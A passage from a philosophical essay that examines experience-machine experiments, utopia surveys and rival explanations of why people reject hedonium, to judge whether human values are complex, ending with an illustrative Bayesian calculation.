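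He also says that he knows of no earlier formal theory of population ethics that captures the value of variety. If there was none, philosophers had barely begun to examine short rules that avoid the most familiar objection to hedonium, which suggests that q is not very high. His own theory may still fail, because he finds its implications for some extremely bad worlds hard to accept and has not yet explained which experiences count as similar.

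Most of the failed proposals are also only a sentence long. Their failure is good evidence that no single sentence captures what we value, but much weaker evidence against rules that would fill a page or two. A rule of that length would still be short enough for a programmer to type in an afternoon, but few people have proposed one.

A designer might need to be cautious even if such a rule exists. One reader of the Arbital article commented that what matters is whether we are confident enough in an exact specification to commit to it irrevocably. The reader thought we would be nowhere near that confident even if everyone were certain they wanted only as much diamond as possible.

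## What experiments find when people are offered artificial bliss

The argument works only if people do reject simple utopias. Philosophers long assumed that people would reject the experience machine. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, lists thirty works that state or imply that the thought experiment decisively refutes hedonism or similar theories. Since 2010, he and others have tested versions of it on students, online workers and philosophers. Most people refuse Nozick's original offer, but the share who choose reality ranges from 13% to more than 90%, depending on how the experimenter describes the choice.

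### People who are already in the machine

In 1994, Adam Kolber suggested asking whether you would leave a machine you were already in. If people refuse to plug in because they value reality, they should also want to get out. If they would rather stay, they may just prefer whatever life they already have, which would be status quo bias.

Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student at the University of North Carolina, tried this on undergraduates who had never studied philosophy. In his story, as The Chronicle of Higher Education retells it, a man in a black jacket and sunglasses comes to your door one Saturday morning. He apologizes for a mix-up that has left your brain plugged into an experience machine, so that your whole life has been a computer program, and asks whether you would like to leave. De Brigard (2010) varied what the students heard about their real lives:

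- When they heard nothing about it, 54% chose to leave.
- When they heard that they were really in a maximum security prison in West Virginia, 13% did.
- When they heard that they were really a multimillionaire artist living in Monaco, 50% did.

De Brigard concluded that people value the life they are used to, even if it is virtual. The Monaco result is the most striking because half of those students turned down an offer of both reality and a fortune.

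But each group had only 24 students, so the difference between 54% and 50% is one student (13 versus 12), and the true figure for the first group could be anywhere from about 35% to 70%.

Even at face value, the results suggest that many people care about reality. Suppose that everyone either always chooses reality, always chooses the machine, or stays wherever they start. Weijers gave students Nozick's original case, and about 84% chose reality. In De Brigard's study, 54% of students chose to leave the machine when they knew nothing about life outside. If the two groups were alike, 54% of people would always choose reality, 30% would stay where they started, and 16% would always choose the machine. This estimate is rough, because the students came from different universities and read quite different stories.

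De Brigard's story also offers no bliss. The life in the machine is the one you have actually lived, with its ordinary mix of good and bad days, so students who chose to leave had no reason to think they were giving up pleasure. Except in the prison case, the experiment tests how attached people are to the life they know, not how much pleasure they would give up for reality.

People can also have good reasons to stay, because leaving would mean losing their friends, family and social standing. Basil Smith (2011) made this objection and ran his own experiments on a more varied group of people from two countries. One of his versions stressed that anyone who left would have to start life anew. The figure for that version was 71%, compared with 59% for one of De Brigard's, which emphasized that life outside was nothing like the life you knew. These are presumably the shares who stayed, since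 Weijers suggests that Smith's heavier emphasis on starting again explains most of the gap. Weijers accepts that the loss of relationships may have made status quo bias look larger than it is, but he thinks some bias would remain.

De Brigard (2025) still holds his view in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, where he adds risk aversion as a second explanation and points to people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. Risk aversion fits his experiment well, because someone who knows nothing about the life outside might stay in the machine out of caution.

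### Choosing for a stranger

Weijers tried to remove these distractions. In August 2012, he surveyed four first-year university classes, two in marketing and two in philosophy. Each student read one of seven scenarios. Of the 79 who read Nozick's, 66 preferred reality. Weijers then changed the scenario in stages, and *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018) reports how much each change shifted the responses. The two middle figures below come from subtracting those shifts from the first figure.

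| Version | What is different | Share choosing reality |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's machine | The original case | 84% |
| Self | Fewer irrelevant details | about 68% |
| Stranger | You decide what is best for a man called Boris | about 56% |
| Stranger, no status quo | Boris has already spent half his life in a machine | 45% |

In the last version, Boris has had most of his enjoyable experiences in the machine. Neither choice would simply continue the life he has now, so a preference for the status quo shouldn't favor either.

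In an earlier paper, *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, Weijers argued that status quo bias was the best explanation of why people stay out. Its role is smaller in these figures, because only 12 of the 40 points come from the one step that changes nothing except Boris's past. Judging for a stranger should also reduce the bias, since you have no attachment to his present life. But you also know nothing about Boris's family, friends or ambitions, so his pleasure is almost the only thing left to consider.

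The 55% majority for the machine in the last version is also uncertain, because with only 77 students the true figure could plausibly be between about 44% and 65%. In a 2011 trial at Victoria University of Wellington, about 60% of 124 students thought Boris should connect when he had already spent half his life in a machine, compared with 48% of 93 students when he hadn't. The gap narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, even on the more lenient of the two common tests. That trial described Boris as still making his own decisions in the machine, whereas the 2012 version said he would only feel as if he were, but the change seems to have made little difference.

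Weijers concludes that his improved scenario provides no strong evidence for or against theories on which only experiences matter to well-being. That conclusion is fair, but the result still counts against the psychological claim that people want only pleasure, because 45% of the students would have sent Boris back to a life they knew was less enjoyable.

### Replacing the machine with a pill

Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) compared an experience machine with a pill. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 29% of their participants accepted a briefly described machine, but 53% accepted the pill. Taking a pill is familiar to people and, unlike using the machine, doesn't require floating in a tank.

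According to the encyclopedia, we shouldn't compare the two figures directly. The pill makes you feel wonderful but leaves you in contact with reality, so losing that contact can't be your reason for refusing it. You may refuse because you want your feelings to suit your circumstances.

The other 47% of participants turned down the pleasure even though they could have kept their homes, their friends and an accurate view of the world. Perhaps they thought constant pleasure would be inappropriate when someone they loved was dying, or they just disliked drugs. Wanting contact with reality can't be the only reason people refuse artificial bliss, and we can't tell from these figures how much it explains their refusal of the machine.

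### The reasons people give

Weijers also asked his students to explain their choices. Of those who refused Nozick's machine, 34% gave reasons that conflicted with the story, such as doubting that the machine would work when the story guarantees that it will. Researchers call this "imaginative resistance". Another 10% exaggerated the story or added to it, which Weijers calls "overactive imagination", and 9% said that it would be depressing to come out every two years. That complaint is a reasonable response to Nozick's 1974 version, but it has nothing to do with whether reality matters.

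Removing these answers lowers the refusal rate less than we might expect. Thirteen students accepted the machine and 66 refused it. If we discard the 34% and the 10% of refusals, about 37 are left, and 74% of the remaining students still choose reality. If we also discard the complaint about the two-year breaks, the figure is about 70%. Both percentages assume that every student who accepted the machine understood the story perfectly. If some did not, the percentages would be higher.

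Some of the discarded answers may also deserve to count. Weijers treated students who called the machine scary or unnatural as having overactive imaginations, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the machine's artificiality was one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing it.

Guido Löhr (2018) found that philosophers were no better than laypeople at keeping to the terms of the thought experiment, though they ought to be. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the laypeople resisted or embellished the story. One philosopher wrote, "I cannot ignore my husband and son," and another wrote that a girlfriend would be sad. Nozick had tried to prevent such answers by letting everyone else plug in too. The philosophers were also inconsistent across different versions of the case, only slightly less so than the laypeople.

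These answers break the rules because philosophers use the machine to test theories of well-being, which concern what is good for the person who plugs in. A father who stays out for his son's sake may agree that he himself would be better off inside. But the argument for complex values concerns everything people care about, including their children, so we should treat a refusal based on duty as evidence that people want more than their own pleasure, not discard it as a misunderstanding.

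Refusing the machine out of duty to others isn't evidence against every form of hedonism. Someone who wanted as much pleasure as possible for everyone would also stay out if other people needed her. The encyclopedia notes that she could do more good by persuading others to plug in than by enjoying the machine herself. Such refusals are therefore weak evidence of how people would judge a world in which everyone was already blissful.

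All of this assumes that the students' stated reasons were their real ones. Weijers grants that they might not have been, and Johansson's experiment with the switched photographs is a good reason to agree with him.

### When your friends have already gone

Smith's point about relationships led Weijers to run two more studies, this time with American adults on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants imagined that it was 2062 and that they had received a permanent offer of a place in an experience machine. In this scenario, they had tried one before and knew that it would be far more enjoyable than ordinary life and free of illness, but would still include some struggle and grief. No other real person would be in there with them, only improved versions of people they liked. Weijers told participants to assume that the machine worked perfectly, ignore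 the effects on anyone else, and say what would be best for themselves.

Of 140 people, 42% said they should accept. Weijers calls this a clean version of Nozick's experience machine case and finds it impressive that nearly half wanted to connect. The share among his students was 16%, but both the wording and the sample had changed.

He then told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own. The participants would never meet them again, whether they plugged in or not, but inside the machine they would have the experience of being with them. This time 68% accepted.

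In *There's No Place Like Home*, Weijers (2019) attributes the difference to people's desire to continue their existing relationships, even if only in simulation, and leaves open whether this is a bias. He concludes that Nozick was wrong to think reality so important. The same explanation fits De Brigard's students who turned down Monaco, since they would have gained money but lost everyone they knew.

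However, the extra sentences about family and friends may have done more than remove relationships from the real world. If everyone you trust has chosen the machine, you have some reason to think it is safe and worth having. You also have nobody left to look after, which may matter because Löhr's participants thought about their dependants even when the story gave them no reason to. The 26-point rise could come from any of these changes.

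Weijers also says that losing existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable, because the share choosing it fell from 58% to 32%. But the studies didn't measure how strongly anyone preferred one life to the other, so a person who narrowly preferred reality counts the same as one who would have given up almost any pleasure for it.

In the first of these studies, people were more likely to plug in if they were interested in virtual reality, had felt depressed during the past week, or scored high on a measure of closed-mindedness. Those who scored higher on a scale of flourishing were somewhat more likely to stay out. When family and friends had already plugged in, most of these differences disappeared, and people with supportive relationships were more likely to plug in too. Weijers warns that he tested many possible predictors without correcting for multiple comparisons, so some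 of these patterns may be due to chance.

### Two lives that feel the same

We can also test whether people value reality by making the two lives equally pleasant. Roger Crisp (2006) compares a life that includes writing a great novel, making scientific discoveries and loving other people with a life in the machine that feels exactly the same. A hedonist has to say that they are equally good. When Richard Rowland (2017) asked people to choose between two equally pleasant lives for a stranger, more than 90% chose the one in touch with reality.

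Rowland didn't let participants say that the lives were equal, so those who thought so had to pick one anyway. Weijers and Nicholls (2018) describe another problem, the "freebie problem", in *Nozick's experience machine thought experiment has many problems*. Participants give up no pleasure by choosing the real life, so even someone who is 99% sure that only pleasure matters should choose it in case she is wrong.

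So Rowland's result is compatible with people caring about reality only a little. Many people refuse the machine even when it offers far more pleasure, which suggests that they care about reality more than a little, but those answers also change the most when experimenters rewrite the story. None of these studies raises the amount of pleasure step by step until each person switches, which would show how much they value reality.

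### Whose idea of a good life

In the argument from simple utopias, "we" refers to human beings in general, but these experiments cover a small part of humanity. De Brigard and Weijers used students at English-speaking universities, and Weijers's later participants were all American. Smith's two-country study comes closest to a cross-cultural test. Its result was similar to De Brigard's, and Weijers takes this as some evidence that students are fairly representative.

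The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects Smith's complaint that the samples were unrepresentative. The experiments were meant to test whether philosophers can rely on their own reactions to the case, and a few hundred students who answer inconsistently are enough to raise doubts about that. But someone who claims that human values are complex also needs to know what people elsewhere think, including people who have never seen *The Matrix* or read Western philosophy.

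Answers may also change over time. The encyclopedia suggests that as virtual reality becomes familiar, fewer people may find the machine strange, and most people might one day plug in. Weijers found that people interested in virtual reality were more likely to accept the machine, which fits this prediction, though both could also appeal to the same kind of person.

Ordinary ideas of well-being also complicate the results. The encyclopedia reports that laypeople have an "evaluative" conception of happiness, in which being happy depends on whether a person's life is good as well as how it feels. Someone who thinks this way may accept that life in the machine is full of pleasure but still call it unhappy because it seems selfish or pointless. Hedonists can't easily avoid this problem by asking what is good for Boris, because many people don't separate what is good for him from what is good about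 how he lives.

Asking about the principle directly doesn't seem to work either. Weijers has asked people without philosophical training whether an event can make your life better or worse if you never experience any of its effects, and whether an insult behind your back makes your life worse if you never notice it. People answer each question confidently but often contradict themselves. This is only his impression from conversations, but it suggests that many people have no settled view on whether things they never experience can affect how well their lives go. A survey may therefore record an opinion that the participant formed while reading it.

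### Why described utopias disappoint

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, collected descriptions of utopian societies from existing writings, added some of his own, and asked several hundred people to rate them online. He reports in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* that none averaged as high as 4 on a five-point scale.

The most popular utopia was about freedom. People can do whatever they like as long as they don't interfere with others, advanced technology lets everyone afford what they want, and everyone has strong friendships and enjoyable things to do. Karnofsky hadn't expected it to win, because his participants overwhelmingly identified with the political left. His government-focused utopia did very badly.

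Single improvements were much more popular. In *Visualizing Utopia*, Karnofsky says that "no one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and "there is no discrimination by race or gender" each scored 4.5 or more. People agree more readily on what to remove from the world than on what a complete world should look like.

Karnofsky thinks this comes from the difficulty of describing a utopia, not from a flaw in the idea. He finds that detailed utopias usually sound dull because nobody has problems to overcome, homogeneous because it is hard to portray many ways of living at once, and alien because they depart so far from what we know. When he reads a summary of B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two*, where people work four hours a day and spend the rest on music, chess and tennis, he accepts that almost every sentence describes an improvement. But he pictures fake smiles and people halfheartedly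 playing tennis while wondering what it is all for. More abstract descriptions avoid some of these problems by letting readers fill in the details, but readers then find them hard to picture and not very exciting.

He also thinks that a description of our world would have horrified most people a thousand years ago, though he believes our world is much better than theirs. They would have judged it all at once, without living through the gradual changes that made it seem normal to us.

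The survey is informal, and Karnofsky didn't test his diagnosis of the three faults. But the low scores weaken the case for treating the rejection of a simple utopia as evidence about values. If people are lukewarm even about a world with freedom, wealth and close friends, their dislike of hedonium may partly reflect a dislike of described utopias in general. A fair test would compare hedonium with a richer utopia described in equal detail.

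Karnofsky puts a world of constant maximum pleasure at the radical end of his range of utopias. He calls it "off-the-charts dull, homogeneous, and alien" and says many people find it unappealing, but reports no rating for it.

### The survey that is missing

No published survey appears to have asked people about hedonium or any other tiled universe. The experiments with machines and pills all concern one person with a life on Earth to give up or return to, and even Karnofsky's utopias contain recognizable people. Many of the reasons people give for staying out of the machine don't apply to a galaxy of tiny blissful minds, which have no families to abandon or earlier lives to miss. People might also have reasons to reject such a galaxy that don't apply to the machine. Neither 84% nor 45% is therefore a reliable estimate of how many people would reject hedonium.

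A useful study could ask about a distant galaxy that no human will ever reach, so that nobody has to give anything up. Each participant would compare a varied civilization there with one of four alternatives: hedonium, a single rich human experience repeated forever, a great many identical happy towns, or a population with varied but entirely imaginary achievements. If people disliked the hedonium but not the towns, for example, repetition alone would not explain their reaction.

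Participants should be able to say that two galaxies are equally good. The researchers could also raise the amount of pleasure in the alternative until each person switched to it or said that no amount would make them switch. This would measure how much the other goods matter and avoid the freebie problem. Participants should also compare each galaxy with an empty one, because someone who thinks hedonium is much worse than a civilization but much better than an empty galaxy has a very different view from someone who sees no value in hedonium.

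A study could test for status quo bias by telling half of the participants that the galaxy already contains the hedonium and asking whether they would replace it with a less blissful civilization. It would need about 270 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 12 percentage points, the size that Weijers found when he altered Boris's past. De Brigard had 24 per version, and Weijers had 124 and 93 in his 2011 trial.

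Researchers would have to recruit in several countries with different religious and philosophical traditions. They could also ask the same people again after giving them the best arguments for and against hedonism and a few weeks to think. People would still be far from reflective equilibrium by then, but their new answers would at least show whether they had begun to move in the direction Dai thought possible.

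## Other explanations of the rejection and how much evidence remains

If a survey found that most people reject hedonium, they might do so because they value things it lacks, or for other reasons. Status quo bias and distrust of the machine hardly apply when the hedonium would be in a distant galaxy, but several other explanations still do, and they predict different patterns of reactions.

An explanation of the rejection undercuts the evidence if someone who valued only pleasure might reject the world for the same reason, perhaps because she pictured it wrongly or doubted that anyone there was happy. If she could not reject it for that reason, then people who do must value something besides pleasure, although it may not be the value that the author of the case had in mind.

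### Disgust and unfamiliarity

If disgust causes the rejection, easily disgusted people will reject hedonium more often than others, and fewer readers will reject the same world when its description is less disgusting. An experimenter could isolate this effect by giving two groups different descriptions. Hedonists feel disgust too, so this explanation weakens the evidence that human value is complex.

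The evidence that disgust distorts moral judgement is weaker than it once seemed. McConnell and Kennett (2016), in *Reasons, Reflection, and Repugnance*, describe two of the experiments. In one, people who read short stories at a filthy desk judged the characters more harshly than people at a clean desk did. In the other, people hypnotised to feel disgust at an ordinary word condemned a character more strongly when the word appeared in the story. McConnell and Kennett advise caution about such results, and later work supports that advice.

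Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, combined 50 published and unpublished studies in which experimenters induced disgust in participants before or while they made a moral judgement. On average, the disgust made judgements harsher by about 0.11 standard deviations. If half of participants would otherwise have rejected a world, a shift of that size would raise the share to about 54%. Landy and Goodwin regard even this small effect as an upper bound, and it disappeared when they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

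*Reexamining the Effect of Gustatory Disgust on Moral Judgment* (Ghelfi and colleagues, 2020) repeated a study of 57 people in which a bitter drink had apparently made moral judgments harsher. Several laboratories gave participants a bitter, neutral or sweet drink and asked them to judge the behavior in six stories. According to FORRT's *A Bad Taste in the Mouth*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, every estimate was compatible with no effect, and some were in the opposite direction.

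In all these studies the disgust came from something irrelevant, such as a desk or a drink. Passing disgust of that kind probably doesn't account for much of the rejection. But someone who reads about hedonium may feel disgust at the imagined world itself, and that could still have a large effect.

If unfamiliarity explains the rejection, people should be just as unhappy with an equally strange world that is full of variety. In one such world, uploaded people, whose minds run on computers, live as whales in simulated oceans, where they compose music, argue about history and bring up children. If readers accept this world but reject hedonium, strangeness isn't their reason. The rejection should also fade as people get used to the idea. McConnell and Kennett report that opposition to human cloning fell from about 90% to about 80% in fifteen years of Gallup polls. That is a slow decline, but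 people had no experience of human clones during those years.

Familiar fiction can mislead us too. Roache and Clarke, in *Bioconservatism, Bioliberalism, and Repugnance*, discuss people's fear that technologies for improving human abilities will lead to something like Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. We tend to judge how likely an outcome is by how easily examples come to mind (the availability heuristic). Their Google search for the novel's title in June 2007 returned about 21.3 million results, while few people knew of any utopian alternative. Someone reading about a universe of bliss may similarly remember Huxley's drugged citizens and suspect a hidden catch. A hedonist might suspect one as well, so this also weakens rejection as evidence that human value is complex.

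### Boredom that nobody feels

Michael Huemer suggests that we react to the boredom we would feel ourselves. If he is right, people should object least to repeating experiences they never tire of, such as drinking cold water when thirsty, and should stop objecting if nobody has the same experience twice. We could isolate this explanation by replacing the mind that replays its best experience for ever with a vast number of short-lived minds that each have the experience once.

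In Yudkowsky's version of the replay, the mind has no capacity for boredom. A reader may still fail to imagine this, just as Löhr's philosophers worried about their families even though the story had provided for them. A hedonist could make the same mistake. Another reader might understand that the mind is never bored and find that the most depressing thing about it, because she values novelty itself. The two readers could describe their reactions in the same words.

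### Numbers, tiny minds and copies

Hedonium's main attraction is the amount of pleasure it contains, and we may be unable to appreciate an amount that large. Suppose our sense of what is at stake grows only with the number of zeros. A civilization of 10¹⁰ people then feels like 10, and a galaxy of 10³⁰ tiny, blissful minds feels like 30. Anyone who felt that each tiny mind mattered less than a third as much as a person would prefer the civilization. Yet even if each mind had only a billionth of a person's pleasure, the galaxy would contain a hundred billion times as much pleasure as the civilization.

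People may reject a simple utopia because they can't imagine the very large number of happy minds in it. This undercuts the rejection as evidence for complex values, because a hedonist's imagination has the same limits, so a hedonist might reject the utopia too. We can test this explanation by using small numbers. Suppose you can give an hour of bliss to ten tiny minds or an hour of ordinary happiness to one person. If you would still choose the person, your reason can't be that you find ten minds hard to imagine.

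You might choose the person because you doubt the tiny minds feel anything. The minds Bostrom described in *Superintelligence* might have no memory, perception or language, and a hedonist who thought they weren't conscious would see no value in a galaxy of them. If this doubt explains the rejection, people should object much less to a galaxy of complete human brains in constant bliss. Consciousness might also come in degrees. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists this among its open questions and asks whether two pains of the same intensity could differ in how conscious they are. If pleasures can differ in this way and the difference affects their value, the bliss of a very simple mind might be real but worth little.

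Doubt about whether the minds are conscious would not alone lead a careful hedonist to reject the galaxy. If she thought there was one chance in a thousand that 10³⁰ minds were conscious, she would still expect 10²⁷ conscious minds on average. But few people reason like this, and most would probably call the galaxy a waste of space.

Other people accept that the minds are conscious but think that identical copies add nothing. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences or share one. He calls the answers Duplication and Unification, and gives several arguments for Duplication:

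- If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would create no further pain, so there would be no objection to doing it on that ground. Bostrom finds this very hard to believe.
- The universe may well be infinite, in which case every possible state of a human brain probably exists somewhere already. On Unification, nothing we did could then add any pain or pleasure to the world.
- Your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it first entered a state that existed nowhere else, and stop two minutes later. Whether it did so would depend on brains in other galaxies that can't affect yours.

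The only explicit view on the question that Bostrom had found in the literature was that of Arnold Zuboff, who defended Unification.

Even if Bostrom is right, counting the minds in hedonium may be difficult. He imagines a computer that runs a conscious mind and has all its wires split lengthwise by a sheet of insulation. He thinks a second experience begins when the insulation goes in, because each half could then work independently. In his view, doubling every small component would not create a second experience if the signals kept rejoining. An AI that saves resources by having many minds share most of their machinery might therefore produce far fewer experiences than it intended.

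Belief in Unification undercuts the evidence, because a hedonist who held it would think that a galaxy of identical minds contained hardly more pleasure than one mind. We can separate out the effect of this belief by making each mind's experience slightly different. Other people believe that there are many experiences but that each further copy is worth less, as MacAskill's theory implies. They value variety as well as pleasure, so their rejection of the utopia reveals a value other than pleasure.

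We can test for all these doubts at once by replacing the bliss with agony. If a galaxy of tiny, identical, suffering minds seems to you a catastrophe, far worse than one such mind, you apparently believe that they feel, that copies count and that numbers matter, so you would need another reason to reject hedonium. The test is imperfect because you might think even a small chance of so much suffering is worth avoiding. Pain and pleasure may also not be exact opposites, as Singer and de Lazari-Radek suspect.

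### Killing people to make room

Muehlhauser and Helm's genie uses all available resources for its tiny minds, which presumably leaves nothing for the people who are already alive. Some readers may object only to the killing, not to hedonium itself. Those readers should be content with hedonium in a galaxy that nobody else will ever use.

A hedonist can't share this objection once the story guarantees that the new minds will have more pleasure than the people they replace, so anyone who does object must value something besides pleasure. In *Value Receptacles*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell notes that most of us would not think it good for someone to die in the prime of life and be replaced by a slightly happier person. He suggests that death is bad partly because it thwarts important plans and projects. He offers this as a refinement that utilitarians can accept, but a utilitarian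 who accepts it no longer believes that only pleasure matters.

Chappell mainly addresses the complaint that utilitarians treat people as mere containers for happiness. He imagines Connie, who has enough antidote to save one of two poisoned people. She realizes the total happiness will be the same whichever she saves, and she feels as indifferent as if she were choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. Chappell thinks she has made a moral mistake, because each person matters separately and she should feel torn between them, even though neither has a stronger claim.

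He proposes a form of utilitarianism in which each person's welfare is a distinct end. Someone who holds this view can object to treating people as replaceable and still believe that only one kind of thing is good for people. The objection adds something to what we value, but it doesn't make the description of our values much longer, because "each person's happiness matters separately" is a short rule.

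Chappell also distinguishes two reasons for valuing pleasure. One is that pleasure is good in itself, whoever has it. The other, which he prefers, is that pleasure is good for the individual who feels it. Someone who values pleasure for the second reason might reject hedonium even in an empty galaxy, where creating it would kill no one, if she thought that a momentary flash of bliss didn't belong to anyone who could benefit from it.

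It is harder to say why people should be irreplaceable. In earlier work, Singer argued that creating a new animal can make up for killing one that isn't self-conscious, but that this isn't true of persons. He relied largely on the "debit view" of preferences, on which an unsatisfied preference is like a debt and satisfying it only cancels the debt. McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, argues that the debit view is untenable. But people might be irreplaceable even if Singer's explanation is wrong.

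We can also object to replacing someone's desires while leaving the person alive. The forum essay *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* discusses the philosopher Richard Arneson's example of a pill that would replace your present desires with a taste for things like mindless work and television. John Rawls objected that views which recommend the pill turn us into "bare persons", who would give up their attachments and loyalties to get more satisfaction. The same objection could explain why people dislike Muehlhauser and Helm's future in which everyone wants only to lie quietly on the ground. If you refuse the pill because you would stop loving your sister, you value your attachment to her, not just having satisfied desires.

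### A future that nobody chose

Readers may also dislike having a future forced on them, as Allan forces one on Carlsmith's Phoebe by drugging her. In *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, Kass (1998) objected to human cloning on similar grounds. He argued that nobody can presume a future clone's consent, and that people who choose a child's genes exercise a kind of despotism over the child, even if they mean well. A designer who specified every feature of a blissful mind would have even more control over it.

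To separate an objection to hedonium itself from an objection to its being imposed, suppose that everyone in a distant civilization studies the question for centuries and then freely decides to become hedonium. If you no longer mind, you were objecting to the imposition. This means you value people's freedom to decide for themselves, which is a value beyond pleasure. But that value concerns how a future comes about rather than what it contains, so it gives you no reason to think the best future is varied.

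The choice also can't be undone, which might worry even a hedonist. Suppose she is 80% sure that hedonium is the best future, worth 100 points, and thinks that otherwise it is worth nothing and some other future is worth 100. Choosing hedonium now has an expected value of 80 points, but waiting until she knew which future was better would get her close to 100. Her reluctance to choose now would show only that she is unsure, so if irreversibility explains why people reject hedonium, their rejection is weaker evidence that human value is complex. To test this explanation, we could add to the thought experiment a dependable group of observers who can change the galaxy back at any time.

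### A rule against repetition

Exploration is useful in everyday life, so we may follow a rule against doing the same thing endlessly. The rule would serve no purpose in a universe whose makers had already found the best experience, but we may still apply it when we judge that universe. Our rejection would then be weaker evidence that human value is complex, because a hedonist needs the rule in ordinary life as much as anyone.

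If this is the explanation, people should object less once they learn that the search is over and nothing better exists. But a rule may still influence us even when we know that it no longer serves its purpose. Roache and Clarke give the example of incest. Our aversion to it probably helps to prevent inbred children, but people still condemn incest between consenting adults when there is no chance of conception. Someone who still dislikes an endless replay could be following such a rule, or could really value variety.

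A better test would use repetition that nobody chose. Suppose two orchestras in galaxies that can never affect each other play identical concerts to identical audiences. Nobody has missed a chance to try something new. If the second concert seems to you to add as much as the first, your dislike of repetition may come only from a rule about how to spend a life. If it seems to add less, you probably value variety itself, although the rule could still be influencing you.

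Many philosophers would say that such a reaction is justified. Chappell (2011) argues in *Value Holism* that the value of a moment depends on what happens at other times in the same life, and that how much a new life adds to the world depends on which lives already exist. If he is right, a millionth replay could be worth less than the first, and people who feel that it is would be correct.

### The wisdom of repugnance

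Defenders of the argument could reply that we can trust a reaction this strong without explaining it. Kass takes that position on cloning. He admits that revulsion is not an argument and that people now accept some things that used to repel them. But in crucial cases, he writes, repugnance is "the emotional expression of deep wisdom, beyond reason's power fully to articulate it". He thinks our horror at incest or cannibalism would not be suspect even if no one could give an argument that fully accounts for it, and that the burden of argument falls on anyone who would dismiss a widespread repugnance as timidity or superstition.

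Kass says people recoil from prospects such as the mass production of identical human beings, which is close to tiling. He thinks we react this way because we sense at once that cloning violates things we rightly hold dear, not because it is new.

McConnell and Kennett reply that Kass gives no way to tell wise repugnance from a dislike of the unfamiliar. People are repelled by different things, and even conservatives have changed their minds about what is repellent. In 1912, Viscount Helmsley told the House of Commons that the behavior of militant suffragettes was "little short of nauseating". Majorities have also felt repugnance at interracial marriage. Kass considers it unacceptable to lick an ice cream in public because it disgusts him.

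McConnell and Kennett don't conclude that we should ignore our emotions. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to hand over Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but compassion stops him. His feelings respond to moral reasons that his explicit beliefs leave out. Similarly, a reader who can't say what is wrong with hedonium may still be responding to a moral reason. Repugnance may alert us to the need for caution, they argue, but it does not have the authority "to end the conversation".

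Some people who find hedonium repellent support uploading or greatly extending human life, and they dismiss other people's repugnance at these things as a fear of the new. Kass would ask why they trust the same feeling when it is their own. To be consistent, they need to point to a difference between the cases.

Roache and Clarke suggest that an intuition may be misleading if it is obviously false, inconsistent, hard to explain or defend, or contrary to a person's more basic beliefs, or if it concerns something far from everyday life. This last sign applies to intuitions about uploading, and even more to intuitions about hedonium.

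It is easier to give testable reasons for rejecting hedonium than for rejecting uploading. A critic of hedonium can point out that its world has no friendship, discovery or variety, then imagine adding one of these and see whether her judgement changes. Opponents of uploading can sometimes give testable reasons too, such as doubt that the upload would be the same person. But someone who can only say that uploading is unnatural gives us much less to test.

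Another possible difference is that repugnance at uploading may fade once people hear about an uploaded friend who still tells jokes and plays the piano. If rejection of hedonium did not fade after a fuller description, that would be a reason to take it more seriously. But Carlsmith's description of optimal pleasure shows that it might fade for some people, so supporters of uploading can't assume that their own rejection of hedonium would survive while their opponents' repugnance at uploading would not.

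They could also become consistent by taking their opponents more seriously. Roache and Savulescu, in *Enhancing Conservatism*, say that people who favor human enhancement often misunderstand conservative objections because they dismiss the values behind them. Someone who wants a hedonist to respect her attachment to friendship and variety might listen more carefully to people attached to an ordinary human lifespan. Roache and Clarke replace Kass's slogan with the claim that there is "wisdom in reflecting on repugnance", and a defender of complex values could accept that claim in both cases.

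### Putting numbers on the evidence

We can use invented probabilities to see how much the rival explanations weaken the argument. In this calculation, "simple" means that we value only pleasure, and "complex" means that we value something else as well, whether that is one thing or hundreds. If the two are equally likely at first, and R stands for rejecting the world, then

P(complex, given R) = P(R, given complex) / [P(R, given complex) + P(R, given simple)]

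Suppose people with complex values would reject hedonium with probability 0.9, and people with simple values would reject it with probability 0.6. People with simple values would sometimes do so because it disgusts them, because they imagine being bored, or because they have doubts about tiny minds.

| Evidence | Probability if values are complex | Probability if values are simple | Chance that values are complex |
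|---|---|---|---|
| One rejection | 0.9 | 0.6 | 60% |
| One rejection of a cleaner case | 0.9 | 0.2 | 82% |
| Three independent rejections | 0.729 | 0.216 | 77% |
| Three fully dependent rejections | 0.9 | 0.6 | 60% |

A single cleaner case is better evidence than three ordinary ones, even if those are independent. But removing one rival explanation doesn't make a case much cleaner. Suppose six separate mistakes or doubts each have a 14% chance of leading someone with simple values to reject the world. Together they produce a rejection about 60% of the time. Removing one raises the chance that values are complex only from 60% to 63%, while removing four raises it to 78%.

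Only the explanations that undercut the evidence affect the 0.6. People who object to replacement or imposition value something besides pleasure, so they count as having complex values.

A cleaner case would also be better evidence against complexity if people accepted it. Acceptance would reduce the chance that values are complex from 50% to 11%, rather than to 20% as in the ordinary case.

Of the worlds that alignment writers have described, the future of imaginary discoveries probably provides the clearest evidence. It can contain a modest number of human-sized minds with different lives, and nothing about it is disgusting or boring. Readers might still imagine the humiliation of learning the truth, even though nobody in that world ever learns it. Hedonium provides the least clear evidence, because almost every rival explanation applies to it.

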